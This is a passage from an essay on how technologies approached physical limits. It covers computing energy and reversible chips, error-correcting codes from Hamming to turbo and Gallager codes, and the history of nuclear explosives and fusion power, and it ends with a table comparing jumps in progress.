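|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per erasure or switch | 3.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules | about 50 |
| Erasures or switches per 8-bit operation | 10 | 1,200 | 120 |
| Energy for wires | Ignored | Multiplies the total by 4 | 4 |

Forethought's ceiling follows from a general law and applies to any machine that erases bits at room temperature. The CMOS ceiling depends on known components, so inventions could raise it. It excludes light-based connections, carbon nanotubes, memory that also computes, and reversible logic. Forethought itself uses the factor of 200 for the current type of chip.

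If energy efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would reach the CMOS ceiling about 16 years after the H100, in the late 2030s. An improvement of 6.5 orders of magnitude, Forethought's figure, would take 44 years. Both estimates assume a constant rate, which is doubtful because progress slowed around 2000.

### Reversible hardware in 2025 and 2026

Reversible chips would avoid both ceilings, but they are still at an early stage. Kahn (2025) reported in May that Vaire claimed its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations, but that nobody outside the company had verified this. In August 2025, Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

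Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives "energy-recovery factors" of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 million cycles a second. If the factor is the energy a normal circuit would use divided by the energy this one used, 1.41 means a saving of 29%, which fits the other report. The adder's figure is more relevant because a bank of capacitors does no computing. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips normally improves by about as much in a year.

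Ice River's logic was deliberately simple. Earley told eeNews Europe that the engineers had concentrated on the resonator and that the next chip would aim for competitive power, performance and area. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's hardware as a proof of concept, and in September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* reported that further demonstrators were needed. Vaire says it has a "deep belief" that all computation will be reversible in 15 years. Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* reports that researchers at Sandia, an American national laboratory, are also studying reversible circuits, partly through simulations.

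Another approach is to cool the computer, since Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, describes a superconducting memory bit that switches at an estimated five times the limit. It works at −269 °C (about 4 K), where the limit is about 72 times lower than at room temperature. But by Carnot's argument, even a perfect refrigerator needs about 71 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 K to room temperature. If the factor of five refers to the limit at 4 K, the total energy per switch, including refrigeration, is at least five times the room-temperature limit. Real refrigerators need considerably more work, and Amir reports that cooling greatly reduces the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

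## Error-correcting codes and the Shannon limit

Error-correcting codes have come closer to their theoretical limit than engines, aircraft, buildings or computers. These codes let a receiver recover a message that noise has damaged, and phones, discs and spacecraft rely on them. Claude Shannon worked out the limit in 1948. The codes on the Voyager probes of 1977 needed about 1.8 times the minimum energy per bit. A new method reduced this to about 1.2 times in 1993, and by 2001 researchers had simulated a code that needed about 1.05 times the minimum.

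### Sending bits through noise

A simple radio link sends a positive pulse for a 1 and a negative pulse for a 0. Noise adds a random amount to each pulse, so the receiver mistakes some 1s for 0s and some 0s for 1s. Repeating each bit reduces these errors. If noise flips 1% of the bits, sending each bit three times and taking a majority vote cuts the error rate to about 0.03%, but the link then carries only a third as much data. More repetitions lower the error rate further, but the data rate falls towards zero as the error rate does.

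Better codes use check bits that each depend on several data bits. Shannon's colleague Richard Hamming found a code that adds three check bits to every four data bits. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in a particular group of four bits even. If noise flips one of the seven bits, every group containing that bit will have an odd number of 1s. Each bit belongs to a different combination of groups, so the odd groups identify the flipped bit and the receiver can correct it.

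Engineers had assumed that fewer errors would always cost more power or more repetition. Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a *capacity*, and that below it a suitable code can make errors as rare as the user likes without lowering the data rate further. Above it, some errors are unavoidable. For a channel with ordinary random noise, the capacity in bits per second is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

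where B is the bandwidth in hertz, S the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second.

### The least energy per bit

For a distant spacecraft with a weak transmitter, the scarce resource is energy. Let Eb be the energy received per data bit and N₀ the noise power per hertz. If the link carries R data bits per second, then S = Eb·R and N = N₀·B. Writing η for R/B, the condition that R must be below C becomes

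η < log₂(1 + η·Eb/N₀), or Eb/N₀ > (2^η − 1)/η.

A channel of bandwidth B can carry at most 2B separate pulses, or symbols, per second. A code that sends two symbols per data bit therefore carries at most B data bits per second. That makes η equal to 1, so Eb/N₀ must be greater than 1.

Engineers express this ratio in decibels (dB), which are ten times its base-10 logarithm, so a ratio of 1 is 0 dB, 2 is about 3 dB and 10 is 10 dB. The limit for a code with two symbols per data bit is a ratio of 1, or 0 dB. Sending more symbols per bit lowers the limit, but never below ln 2, or −1.59 dB. If the noise comes only from heat, N₀ equals kT, so the minimum energy per received bit is kT ln 2, the same as Landauer's limit for erasing a bit.

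Without any code, a link needs a signal-to-noise ratio per bit of 9.6 dB, or 9.1, to keep errors down to one bit in 100,000, according to *Channel Coding*, a history of the field by Costello and Forney (2006). A perfect code could therefore cut the energy needed by at most a factor of 9, or 13 with unlimited bandwidth. This headroom was small from the start compared with the factor of 690 at the first official airspeed record. But space agencies would pay a great deal for a fraction of a decibel, since the alternative was a bigger antenna or less data.

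### A proof without a decoder

Shannon's proof chooses the code at random. Suppose each message is a block of n symbols and the code carries R bits per symbol, so that it needs 2^(nR) different patterns, called codewords. The receiver looks for a codeword that noise could plausibly have turned into the signal it received. In a long block, the chance that any particular wrong codeword looks plausible is about 2^(−nC), where C is now the capacity per symbol. The chance that at least one wrong codeword looks plausible is then at most about

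2^(nR) × 2^(−nC) = 2^(−n(C − R)).

If the code rate R is below the channel capacity C, the probability of a decoding error, averaged over random codes, falls towards zero as the blocks get longer. At least one code must do as well as this average, and most come close.

But a random code has no pattern to help with decoding. If each block holds 500 data bits, the receiver would have to compare the signal with 2^500 (about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰) codewords. Science News repeats a saying among coding theorists that almost all codes are good, except the ones they know about. The proof showed that a level of performance was possible without showing how to build something that reached it, as the human brain does in arguments about AI.

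### From Golay to Galileo

The limit depends on how many symbols a code sends per data bit, so the table compares each code with the limit at its own rate. Most of the figures come from Costello and Forney's history or follow from it.

| Date | Code | Energy per bit needed (dB) | Limit (dB) | Gap (dB) | Energy needed divided by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | No code | 9.6 | 1.8 | 7.8 | 6.1 |
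| 1949 | Golay code | 7.3 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| 1969 | Mariner probes | 5.8 | −1.0 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| 1977 | Voyager probes | 2.3 | −0.2 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| about 1992 | Galileo probe | 0.8 | −1.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 1993 | Turbo code | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 2001 | Improved Gallager code | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.05 |

The error rate is one in 100,000, except for Galileo (one in five million) and the 2001 code (one in a million). Galileo's limit assumes six symbols per data bit.

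The last two codes use pulses with only two levels, which raises the limit by about 0.2 dB. The turbo code was 0.5 dB from this higher limit, and the 2001 code was 0.04 dB from it. For a related design, researchers calculated a gap of 0.0045 dB with infinitely long blocks.

For the first two decades, most researchers used algebra to design codes whose codewords differed from each other in as many places as possible. Their decoders usually began by turning each pulse into a definite 0 or 1, which discarded information about how clear the pulse had been and resulted in a loss of 2–3 dB. At a workshop in Florida in 1971, a coding theorist gave a talk that became famous for declaring that coding was dead. The engineer Irwin Jacobs stood up with an integrated circuit in his hand and said that the circuit was the future of coding.

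Jacobs was right about the next twenty years. Much of the progress came from convolutional codes, in which each transmitted symbol depends on the last several data bits. In 1967 Andrew Viterbi published a method that decodes them by keeping the most likely bit sequence so far for each possible state of the encoder's memory. Six bits of memory give 64 states, and each additional bit doubles the decoding work. Voyager combined a 64-state code with an algebraic code that removed most of the remaining errors.

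When Galileo's main antenna failed to open on the way to Jupiter, engineers reprogrammed the spacecraft to use a convolutional code with 14 bits of memory. The decoder on Earth had to track 16,384 states, 256 times as many as the decoder for Voyager. The additional states and other improvements together brought the code only 0.6 dB closer to its Shannon limit.

### Two decoders that share their evidence

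Two French professors, Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux, developed the new method. Berrou designed circuits, and *Closing In on the Perfect Code* (Guizzo, 2004) recounts that the pair were surprised that digital receivers did not use feedback, a standard technique in amplifiers. They ran their first simulations in 1991 and, with Thitimajshima, presented the results in *Near Shannon Limit Error-Correcting Coding and Decoding* at a conference in Geneva in 1993.

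Their encoder takes a block of 65,536 data bits. A small, 16-state convolutional encoder computes check bits from the data, and an identical encoder computes a second set from the same data in a scrambled order. The transmitter sends the data bits and half of each set of check bits, which makes two symbols per data bit.

Instead of firm 0s and 1s, the receiver works with

L = ln(probability that the bit is 1 / probability that it is 0).

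A positive L favours 1, a negative L favours 0, and a value near zero means that the evidence is weak. Decoding then goes as follows:

1. The receiver converts each pulse into a value of L.
2. The first decoder combines these values with the first set of check bits and computes a new L for every data bit.
3. It subtracts what it already had for each bit, which leaves only what its own checks added.
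4. The receiver scrambles these differences into the second encoder's order. The second decoder adds them to the evidence from the pulses and applies its own check bits.
5. The second decoder sends back only what its checks added, and the first decoder starts again.
6. After several rounds the decoders agree on nearly every bit, and the sign of L gives the answer.

Suppose a transmitted 1 arrives as a weak pulse with L = −0.4, which means a 40% chance that the bit is a 1. The first decoder's checks add 1.2, which raises L to 0.8, or 69%. The second decoder's checks add another 1.5, which raises L to 2.3, or 91%. The second decoder returns only the 1.5 to the first. If it returned the full 2.3, the first decoder would treat its own 1.2 as new evidence and overestimate the probability of a 1.

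The scrambling also helps each decoder give the other new information. Bits that are neighbours in one order are usually far apart in the other, so a cluster of errors that one decoder cannot correct reaches the other as scattered single errors. Scrambling also makes the code resemble the random codes in Shannon's proof.

Berrou compares turbo decoding to solving a crossword, in which the words across help with the words down. Guizzo says four to ten rounds are usually enough, but Berrou and colleagues used 18 to get within 0.7 dB of the Shannon limit. Costello and Forney estimate that this decoder took about as much work as Voyager's.

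Exchanging evidence like this only approximates the best possible decoding, because the two decoders' evidence is never fully independent. In a lecture, *Approaching the Shannon Limit* (2005), the coding theorist Robert McEliece called coding before 1993 "hopelessly mired" in exact decoding. Turbo codes also do badly by the standard that algebraic theorists had used, because some pairs of their codewords differ in only a few places. This matters little until the error rate drops below about one in 100,000, after which it falls more slowly as power rises.

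### Gallager's forgotten codes

Robert Gallager had invented a similar method in his doctoral thesis at MIT in the early 1960s. In his *low-density parity-check* codes, each check covers only a few bits. In one simple version, every bit belongs to three checks and every check covers six bits. The decoder passes probabilities back and forth between bits and checks until the values settle.

McEliece shows how well this version works on a channel that loses symbols but never corrupts them. A check can restore a missing bit only if it has the other five. If each symbol has a probability p of being lost, and x is the share of values passed from bits to checks that are still missing, the share in the next round is

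p(1 − (1 − x)⁵)².

The term (1 − x)⁵ is the chance that all five other bits in a check are known. A value stays missing only if the channel lost the symbol and two checks fail to restore it. The outer exponent is 2, although each bit belongs to three checks, because the decoder leaves out the check that will receive the value. Turbo decoders subtract the information they already had for the same reason.

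If the missing share, p, starts at 0.40, it falls to 0.34, 0.31 and 0.28, and eventually to zero. If p is above 0.429, the missing share stops falling before it reaches zero. At that threshold, the channel's capacity is 0.571 bits per symbol and the code carries 0.5, or 88% of the limit. Designers later improved the codes by letting some bits belong to many more checks than others. This change alone brought Gallager's codes within 0.04 dB of the limit for two-level signals in 2001.

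Yet coding theorists largely ignored his codes for more than thirty years. David MacKay and Daniel Spielman independently rediscovered similar codes in the mid-1990s, shortly after turbo codes appeared.

One explanation for the neglect of Gallager's codes is that the hardware of the time was too limited. Costello and Forney find the neglect easy to understand in the 1960s and 1970s, when the codes were much too complex for the available electronics. McEliece likewise points out that MacKay could simulate the codes' performance on powerful computers that Gallager did not have.

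This explanation is weaker for the 1980s. By McEliece's formula, each round of decoding the simple version takes 12 messages between bits and checks per data bit. With 50 rounds, a test on ten million data bits takes 6 billion messages. A computer that handled 100,000 messages a second, roughly what a good university machine could do around 1980, would have finished in 17 hours. Building a decoder fast enough for a real link was harder, but Galileo's engineers built one that did far more work per bit than Gallager's method required.

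Neglect therefore probably accounts for most of the final decade or more of the delay. In 1981 Michael Tanner published a general theory of codes like Gallager's and pointed out that their decoders would suit parallel chips, but hardly anyone followed it up until 1995. Costello and Forney note that the people who rediscovered Gallager's codes came from computer science and physics. Coding theorists had set the codes aside for a good reason, their cost, but few seem to have checked whether it still applied.

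### How sudden was 1993?

The result surprised the experts. Many assumed the French team had made a 3 dB error, and some did not bother to read the paper. Other laboratories confirmed the result within about a year.

How much turbo codes improved on earlier codes depends on the comparison. Guizzo puts the gap to the Shannon limit before turbo codes at about 3.5 dB, which is close to what a 64-state convolutional code achieves alone. But Voyager's combined code was already only 2.5 dB from its own limit. Measured from the 9.6 dB needed without a code to the 0 dB limit, Voyager's code covered 76% of the distance and the turbo code covered 93%. The turbo code needed 1.6 dB less than Voyager's, or 31% less power.

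Galileo's code used almost as little energy per bit as the turbo code, but it sent about six symbols per data bit instead of two, and its decoder had 1,024 times as many states as each of the turbo decoders. Compared with Galileo's code, the turbo code mainly saved bandwidth and computation.

AI Impacts' method of counting years gives different answers for different measures:

| Earlier trend | Gap measured in decibels | Gap measured by the proportion removed |
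|---|---|---|
| No code in 1948 to Voyager in 1977 | No jump | 16 years ahead |
| No code in 1948 to Galileo in 1992 | 8 years ahead | 29 years ahead |

In the right-hand column, halving the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 dB counts the same as halving it from 8 to 4 dB, although the first saves about 2% of the power and the second saves 60%. Since engineers were trying to save power, decibels are the better measure. Measured in decibels, the 1993 improvement was less than the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

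Other researchers were close to the same idea. In the late 1980s, Erik Paaske and Oliver Collins separately proposed an improvement to NASA's standard combined code, the type Voyager used. The change fed the most reliable bits from the algebraic decoders back into the convolutional decoder, which gained about 1 dB. Engineers later used it to rescue Galileo. Another paper at the Geneva conference described passing on only new evidence. Someone else would probably have found a similar method within a few years if Berrou and Glavieux had not.

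When turbo codes arrived, the limit had not changed in 45 years, and the energy needed was already less than twice the minimum. Shannon's theory had given engineers a target, and his proof favoured long codes that looked random, but it did not show how to decode such codes with little computation. Turbo codes provided a method, and the theory took longer to develop. *Channel polarization* (Arıkan, 2008) described another kind of code and proved that it approaches capacity on a broad class of two-input channels. The work of encoding and decoding a block of N symbols grows only in proportion to N log N.

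On a channel with ordinary random noise, a better code can now save very little power. But the limit applies to a particular channel, and engineers can sometimes switch to another. By the mid-1990s, modems that used advanced codes could send up to 33,600 bits per second over an ordinary telephone line. In 1998 a new standard, which used no error-correcting code, allowed up to 56,000 by connecting users more directly to the telephone network's digital backbone.

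## Nuclear energy: fission weapons and fusion power

Fission splits heavy atomic nuclei and fusion joins light ones, and both draw on the energy that holds nuclei together. Physicists knew early in the twentieth century that this energy was far greater than that of any chemical fuel or explosive. Fission went from discovery to a weapon in less than seven years. Researchers have worked on controlled fusion since the early 1950s, but it has yet to supply any electricity, although it offers about four times as much energy per kilogram as fission.

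### Energy per kilogram

Burning fuel or setting off TNT rearranges the outer electrons of atoms, which releases a few electronvolts per atom. Rearranging the protons and neutrons in a nucleus releases millions of electronvolts (MeV). Splitting a uranium-235 nucleus releases about 200 MeV, or 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, and a kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei.

The easiest fusion reaction joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It yields only 17.6 MeV, but the two nuclei together weigh about 1/47 as much as a uranium nucleus, so fusion releases more energy per kilogram than fission.

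| Material | Joules per kilogram | Compared with TNT |
|---|---|---|
| TNT | 4.2 × 10⁶ | 1 |
| Uranium-235, all split | 8.2 × 10¹³ | 20 million |
| Deuterium and tritium, all fused | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 80 million |
| Any matter, all turned into energy | 9 × 10¹⁶ | 21 billion |

The last row gives the most general limit, which follows from Einstein's E = mc². Reaching it would require antimatter, which takes more energy to make than it returns. Fission converts about 0.09% of the fuel's mass into energy, and deuterium–tritium fusion converts about 0.4%.

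### Thirty-five years without a method

In 1903 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy calculated that radioactive decay releases at least 20,000 times, and perhaps a million times, as much energy as any chemical change in the same amount of matter. Soddy soon began telling audiences that whoever learned to control this energy would have an immensely powerful weapon. Einstein published the equivalence of mass and energy in 1905 and suggested testing it on radium. In 1920 the astronomer Arthur Eddington proposed that stars shine by turning hydrogen into helium, and wondered whether people might one day use the same energy for their welfare or their suicide.

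None of this made it possible to release the energy on demand. Radium takes 1,600 years to lose half its atoms, and neither heat nor pressure sped up its decay. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons. Each reaction released about 17 MeV, many times the energy of the proton that caused it. But at half an MeV per proton, only about one proton in a hundred million caused a reaction, so the beam used roughly three million times as much energy as the reactions released.

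Rutherford, who ran the laboratory, had this in mind in September 1933 when he dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". He was right about every method then known. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London, and within weeks he realised that if a neutron could trigger a reaction that released two more neutrons, the process would keep itself going without a beam. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, but he did not know of any element that would behave like this.

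### What changed in 1938 and 1939

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 by bombarding it with neutrons, but thought they had made heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nuclei might have broken apart, but hardly anyone took this seriously. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium, among the products. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained within weeks that the uranium nucleus had split. By the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York had found that each fission releases two or more neutrons on average.

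Neutrons made the difference because they have no electric charge. A proton has to overcome the repulsion of the nucleus, while a neutron can drift in at room temperature. What happens next depends on k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to split another nucleus. After m generations, one fission has led to

k^m

fissions in the current generation. If k is 0.99, a chain produces about 100 fissions in total and dies out. If k is 1.01, there are about 21,000 fissions in the thousandth generation, and the number keeps growing. Fermi's team in Chicago first brought k just above one in December 1942.

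This feedback occurs inside a piece of fuel, which is different from a technology speeding up its own improvement. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) similarly distinguishes the jump that occurs when a pile of uranium suddenly becomes reactive from the jump in the history of explosives.

### The jump of 1945

Engineers compare explosives by the mass of TNT that has the same effect as one kilogram of the explosive. This figure had risen from about 0.5 to 2 kilograms in a thousand years. The nuclear bombs of 1945 reached about 4,500, even counting the weight of the whole bomb. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier exponential trend.

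The early data are sparse, but the size of the jump hardly depends on them. AI Impacts still finds a jump of more than 3,000 years if it leaves out early gunpowder or assumes a linear trend. With the round figures above, a linear trend would put the bomb about three million years early.

Progress also became faster after the jump. By 1960 the best weapons were 5 million times as powerful as TNT, according to Grace. That implies growth of about 60% a year from 1945, compared with about 0.1% a year before. Much of the gain came from fusion weapons, which the United States first tested in 1952. The headroom had fallen to a factor of 16, measured against pure fusion fuel, which is 80 million times as powerful as TNT.

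AI Impacts attributes the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energies and sees no direct link with the chain reaction. The gap explains why the jump was so large, but the chain reaction explains why it came in the 1940s, since the gap had always existed and physicists had already known about it for four decades. AI Impacts expects that energy storage may make a similar jump in the far future, because nuclear fuel holds so much more energy than chemical fuel, but it gives no date.

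The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, which Grace presumes was far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. She lists this spending among four possible causes of the jump, along with the new physics, the late understanding that a bomb was possible, and the threshold that a chain reaction has to cross. The spending was itself a response to the discovery, and in 1930 there would have been no known reaction to spend the money on. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that a few years before the bombs were used, even physicists mostly thought them impossible, so nobody had weighed up the investment and rejected it.

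### A much smaller change in cost

The price of explosive power tells a different story. These are AI Impacts' estimates in 2014 dollars:

| Date | Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Ammonium nitrate | $5,600 |
| 1920 | TNT | $10,500 |
| 1946 | Nuclear bombs, cost of one more | $16,800 |
| 1946 | Nuclear bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| 2010s | Planned American weapons | $400 |

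By these figures, the first nuclear bombs were no cheaper than TNT for the same energy, and about ten times as expensive if development costs are included. But the 1920 prices cover only the explosive material, while the nuclear prices cover finished bombs, so the comparison overstates the relative cost of nuclear weapons. The last figure is very rough, because some of the planned weapons may have been refurbished old ones. AI Impacts sees no clear evidence of a jump in cost, but without a long series of prices it cannot say how large one would have been.

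Energy is also a crude measure of what a military buyer wants. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that the wartime bombs cost about as much per person killed as conventional firebombing, even with the whole project's cost included. By 1950, when the United States had over 100 bombs, they were about ten times cheaper by this measure. That is a large change in five years, but much smaller than the factor of 2,000 in energy per kilogram.

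One explanation from AI Impacts is that people search hard for small improvements in whatever they care about most. They cared more about cost than weight, which left less room for a sudden improvement in cost. This is plausible for explosives before the war, but it can't explain why nuclear bombs cost about the same as TNT. Their price depended on how hard it was to produce the nuclear material, which had nothing to do with the price of TNT, so the match looks like a coincidence.

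In civil nuclear power, too, energy density improved far more than cost. Uranium-235 holds nearly three million times as much energy per kilogram as coal, but nuclear electricity has never been dramatically cheaper than electricity from coal, because fuel is a small part of the cost of a nuclear power station.

### What fusion requires

Deuterium and tritium nuclei are both positively charged, so they repel each other and fuse only if they collide very fast. In practice, this requires heating the fuel to more than 100 million °C. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from the nuclei. No solid wall could hold it, and it loses heat quickly.

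In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how good the insulation has to be. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, set out his reasoning and extend it to modern experiments. Each reaction gives a neutron 14.1 MeV and a helium nucleus 3.5 MeV. The neutron escapes, but the helium nucleus can stay and heat the plasma. If there are n fuel nuclei per cubic metre, half of each kind, the heating per cubic metre is

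¼n²⟨σv⟩ε,

where ε is the 3.5 MeV and ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei react at a given temperature. The plasma holds heat of 3nT per cubic metre, where T is the temperature in units of energy. If this heat leaks out in a time τ, called the confinement time, the loss is 3nT/τ. The plasma can keep itself hot, or *ignite*, when heating at least equals loss. Setting the two equal and multiplying by T gives

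nTτ = 12T²/(⟨σv⟩ε).

The left side is the *triple product* of density, temperature and confinement time. Between about 100 and 200 million °C, ⟨σv⟩ grows roughly as T², so the right side hardly changes and a single number can serve as the target. With radiation losses included, Wurzel and Hsu put the minimum for ignition at 2.9 × 10²¹ keV seconds per cubic metre, at about 160 million °C. The minimum for fusion power to equal heating power is 4.6 × 10²⁰, in the same units. (Physicists measure T in thousands of electronvolts, or keV, and 1 keV is 11.6 million °C.)

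Higher density can make up for a shorter confinement time, and vice versa. Magnetic machines hold a plasma far thinner than air for about a second, while lasers crush a pellet to enormous density for about a ten-billionth of a second. But below about 50 million °C, a plasma radiates more energy than the helium nuclei supply, whatever its density. A machine at the Sandia laboratory has reached a triple product above 10²¹, but at only 30 million °C, where few nuclei react.

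Lawson's condition is a minimum that a fusion reactor must exceed before it can get usable energy from its fuel. Engines, aircraft and buildings have no limit of this kind. A steam engine with an efficiency of 0.5% could still pump out a mine, but a fusion reactor that returns half its heating energy is useless as a power source.

### Rapid progress, then a standstill

The most successful magnetic machine is the tokamak, a Soviet design that holds the plasma in a ring. The table uses data from Wurzel and Hsu's survey and its update, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025). All the machines in the table are tokamaks except ZETA, which was an earlier type.

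| Date | Machine | Triple product | Ignition minimum divided by record | Growth per year since previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA, Britain | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 3 million | – |
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 150,000 | 29% |
| 1978 | Alcator A, United States | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 120 | 120% |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 24 | 31% |
| 1991 | JET, Britain | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 5 | 26% |
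| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 4 | 8% |

From 1969 to 1995, the record doubled every 1.7 years on average, almost as fast as the energy efficiency of computers. No tokamak has exceeded the 1995 record.

The last rows make ignition look closer than it was. The minimum assumes a pure plasma at one ideal temperature, but real plasmas contain impurities and are hottest in the middle. TFTR's record plasma was about three times hotter than the ideal, and its fusion power was 16% of its heating power. JET reached 63% in 1997, the best result for a tokamak, with a lower triple product than TFTR's.

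Wurzel and Hsu find that fusion designs in general advance quickly at first and slow down as they approach the point where energy out equals energy in. Tokamak progress slowed for more than one reason. A bigger plasma keeps its heat longer, so the obvious next step was a much larger machine, but no single government wanted to pay for one. Congress also cut the American fusion budget by about a third in 1996, and TFTR closed the following year. In 2006 a group of governments agreed to build ITER, a giant tokamak in France. The 2025 update gives 2039 as the date for ITER's projected triple product of 7.4 × 10²¹, and 2027 for a similar projection for SPARC, a smaller private tokamak with stronger magnets.

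The standstill is also partly due to a change of aims. In 2023, JET released a record 69 million joules (69 MJ) of fusion energy in one experiment. But its operators were testing long pulses for ITER, and the fusion power was only 37% of the heating power.

Many private companies have chosen less proven designs that they hope will be cheaper to build. MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) reports that one such company, General Fusion, announced in October 2026 that it had heated plasma to about 12 million °C. Tokamaks had reached roughly that temperature by 1974.

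### Ignition at Livermore

The machine that finally got more fusion energy out than it put in was a laser. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California fires 192 beams into a small metal can. The can fills with X-rays, which crush a capsule of deuterium and tritium. NIF opened in 2009 with the goal of a gain above one, according to AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026), and took until December 2022 to reach it. Gain here means the fusion energy divided by the laser energy that reaches the target. Wurzel and Hsu's data include these results:

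| Date | Fusion energy (MJ) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 0.017 | 0.01 |
| February 2021 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| August 2021 | 1.3 | 0.69 |
| December 2022 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| February 2024 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

The steepest rise came in August 2021, when the fuel first heated itself faster than it lost heat. The extra heat sped up fusion, and the fuel reached nearly double the temperature of the February experiment. At its earlier exponential pace, NIF would have taken about another six years to release as much energy. On a linear trend it would have taken another 53 years, so the result is a discontinuity only if the earlier trend was linear. Compared with all fusion machines, the August gain was only a tenth higher than JET's in 1997.

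The gain then grew sixfold by April 2025, or 63% a year. *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), a Russian news report from November 2026, still lists the 8.6 MJ of April 2025 as the record. If no higher gain came in those nineteen months, average growth since August 2021 falls to about 40% a year, close to the pace before August 2021. The report also describes a new capsule in which the shell's tungsten content changes gradually instead of abruptly, which reduces mixing between shell and fuel. This raised the yield to as much as 2.2 times that of the closest comparable experiment. According to *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026), damage to the optics forced NIF to limit its laser energy temporarily.

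NIF is still a long way from a power plant. Its lasers draw around 300 MJ from the grid to deliver 2 MJ, so even the record experiment released only about 3% as much energy as the lasers drew. Wurzel and Hsu think a practical laser plant needs a gain of about 100. NIF's capsules hold roughly 0.2 milligrams of fuel, which would release about 70 MJ if all of it fused. That would be a gain of about 35 on 2 MJ of laser energy, so a plant would need to use a different target and burn more of the fuel. It would also have to fire 5 to 20 times a second, whereas NIF took nearly three years to achieve its first ten ignitions, according to OKDIARIO's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser at a target*.

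### What an observer could have known

An observer in 1930 could have known that nuclei held millions of times more energy per kilogram than TNT. That gap suggested that explosives would probably improve by a huge factor in one step if anyone found a way to release the energy quickly. It didn't indicate when this would happen, because it had been just as large in 1905, and the neutron, which proved essential to releasing the energy, was still undiscovered in 1930. H. G. Wells had taken the idea from Soddy's writings for a novel published in 1914, in which scientists learn to release atomic energy in 1933 and nations fight with atomic bombs in the 1950s. His dates were remarkably close to the real ones, but he had no evidence for them.

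By 1955 the evidence seemed much more encouraging. Fission had produced bombs, submarines and a small power station within sixteen years of its discovery, and fusion had already worked in weapons. That August the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted controlled fusion power within two decades. Twenty years later, the best triple product was still about 2,000 times too small for ignition. Weapon designers could heat the fuel with a fission explosion, but a power plant needs a gentler method, and the bomb's success was no evidence of how hard that method would be to find.

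Lawson's report of the same year was a better guide than the headroom, because it stated what a reactor had to achieve. Once ZETA had run in 1957, comparing its results with Lawson's requirements would have shown that the best machine fell short by a factor of about three million. But a known target and a good record of progress were not enough to predict when the target would be met. In 1995, a forecaster who extended the average growth since 1969 would have expected a tokamak to meet the minimum for ignition by about 1998. As of April 2026, NIF was still the only facility to have demonstrated a gain above one, according to Inertia Enterprises (2026), a company that plans to build laser fusion plants.

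## The cases compared, and what larger samples show

The six technologies differed widely in headroom, in their usual rate of improvement and in how suddenly they improved. The table gives the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, with a range where the size depends on the scale or the starting point. Nuclear energy has two rows because explosives and power plants had very different histories.

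| Technology | Ceiling (year known) | Headroom | Usual growth per year | Largest jump | What set it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat engines | Carnot's limit for burning fuel (1824) | 9 in 1890 | 1.6% | 1897: 0–50 years | Burning fuel inside the cylinder |
| Aircraft speed | Orbital speed (1687) | 21 in 1955 | 7% | 1956: 4–19 years | Jet engines and military spending |
| Skyscraper height | Crushing limit of a straight steel column (1800s) | 6.3 in 2004 | 1.5% | 2010: 27–118 years | Stronger concrete, a new layout and a developer who owned the district |
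| Energy per computation | Feynman's estimate for electronic switches (1985) | 10¹¹ in 1985 | 56% | None | – |
| Error-correcting codes | Shannon's limit (1948) | 1.8 in 1977 | 4% | 1993: 0–8 years | Two decoders that exchange evidence |
| Explosives | Complete fusion of the fuel (roughly 1920) | 40 million in 1940 | 0.1% | 1945: about 7,000 years | Fission, followed by the Manhattan Project |
| Fusion power | None, but a minimum for ignition (1955) | 150,000 times short in 1969 | 50% | No clear jump | – |

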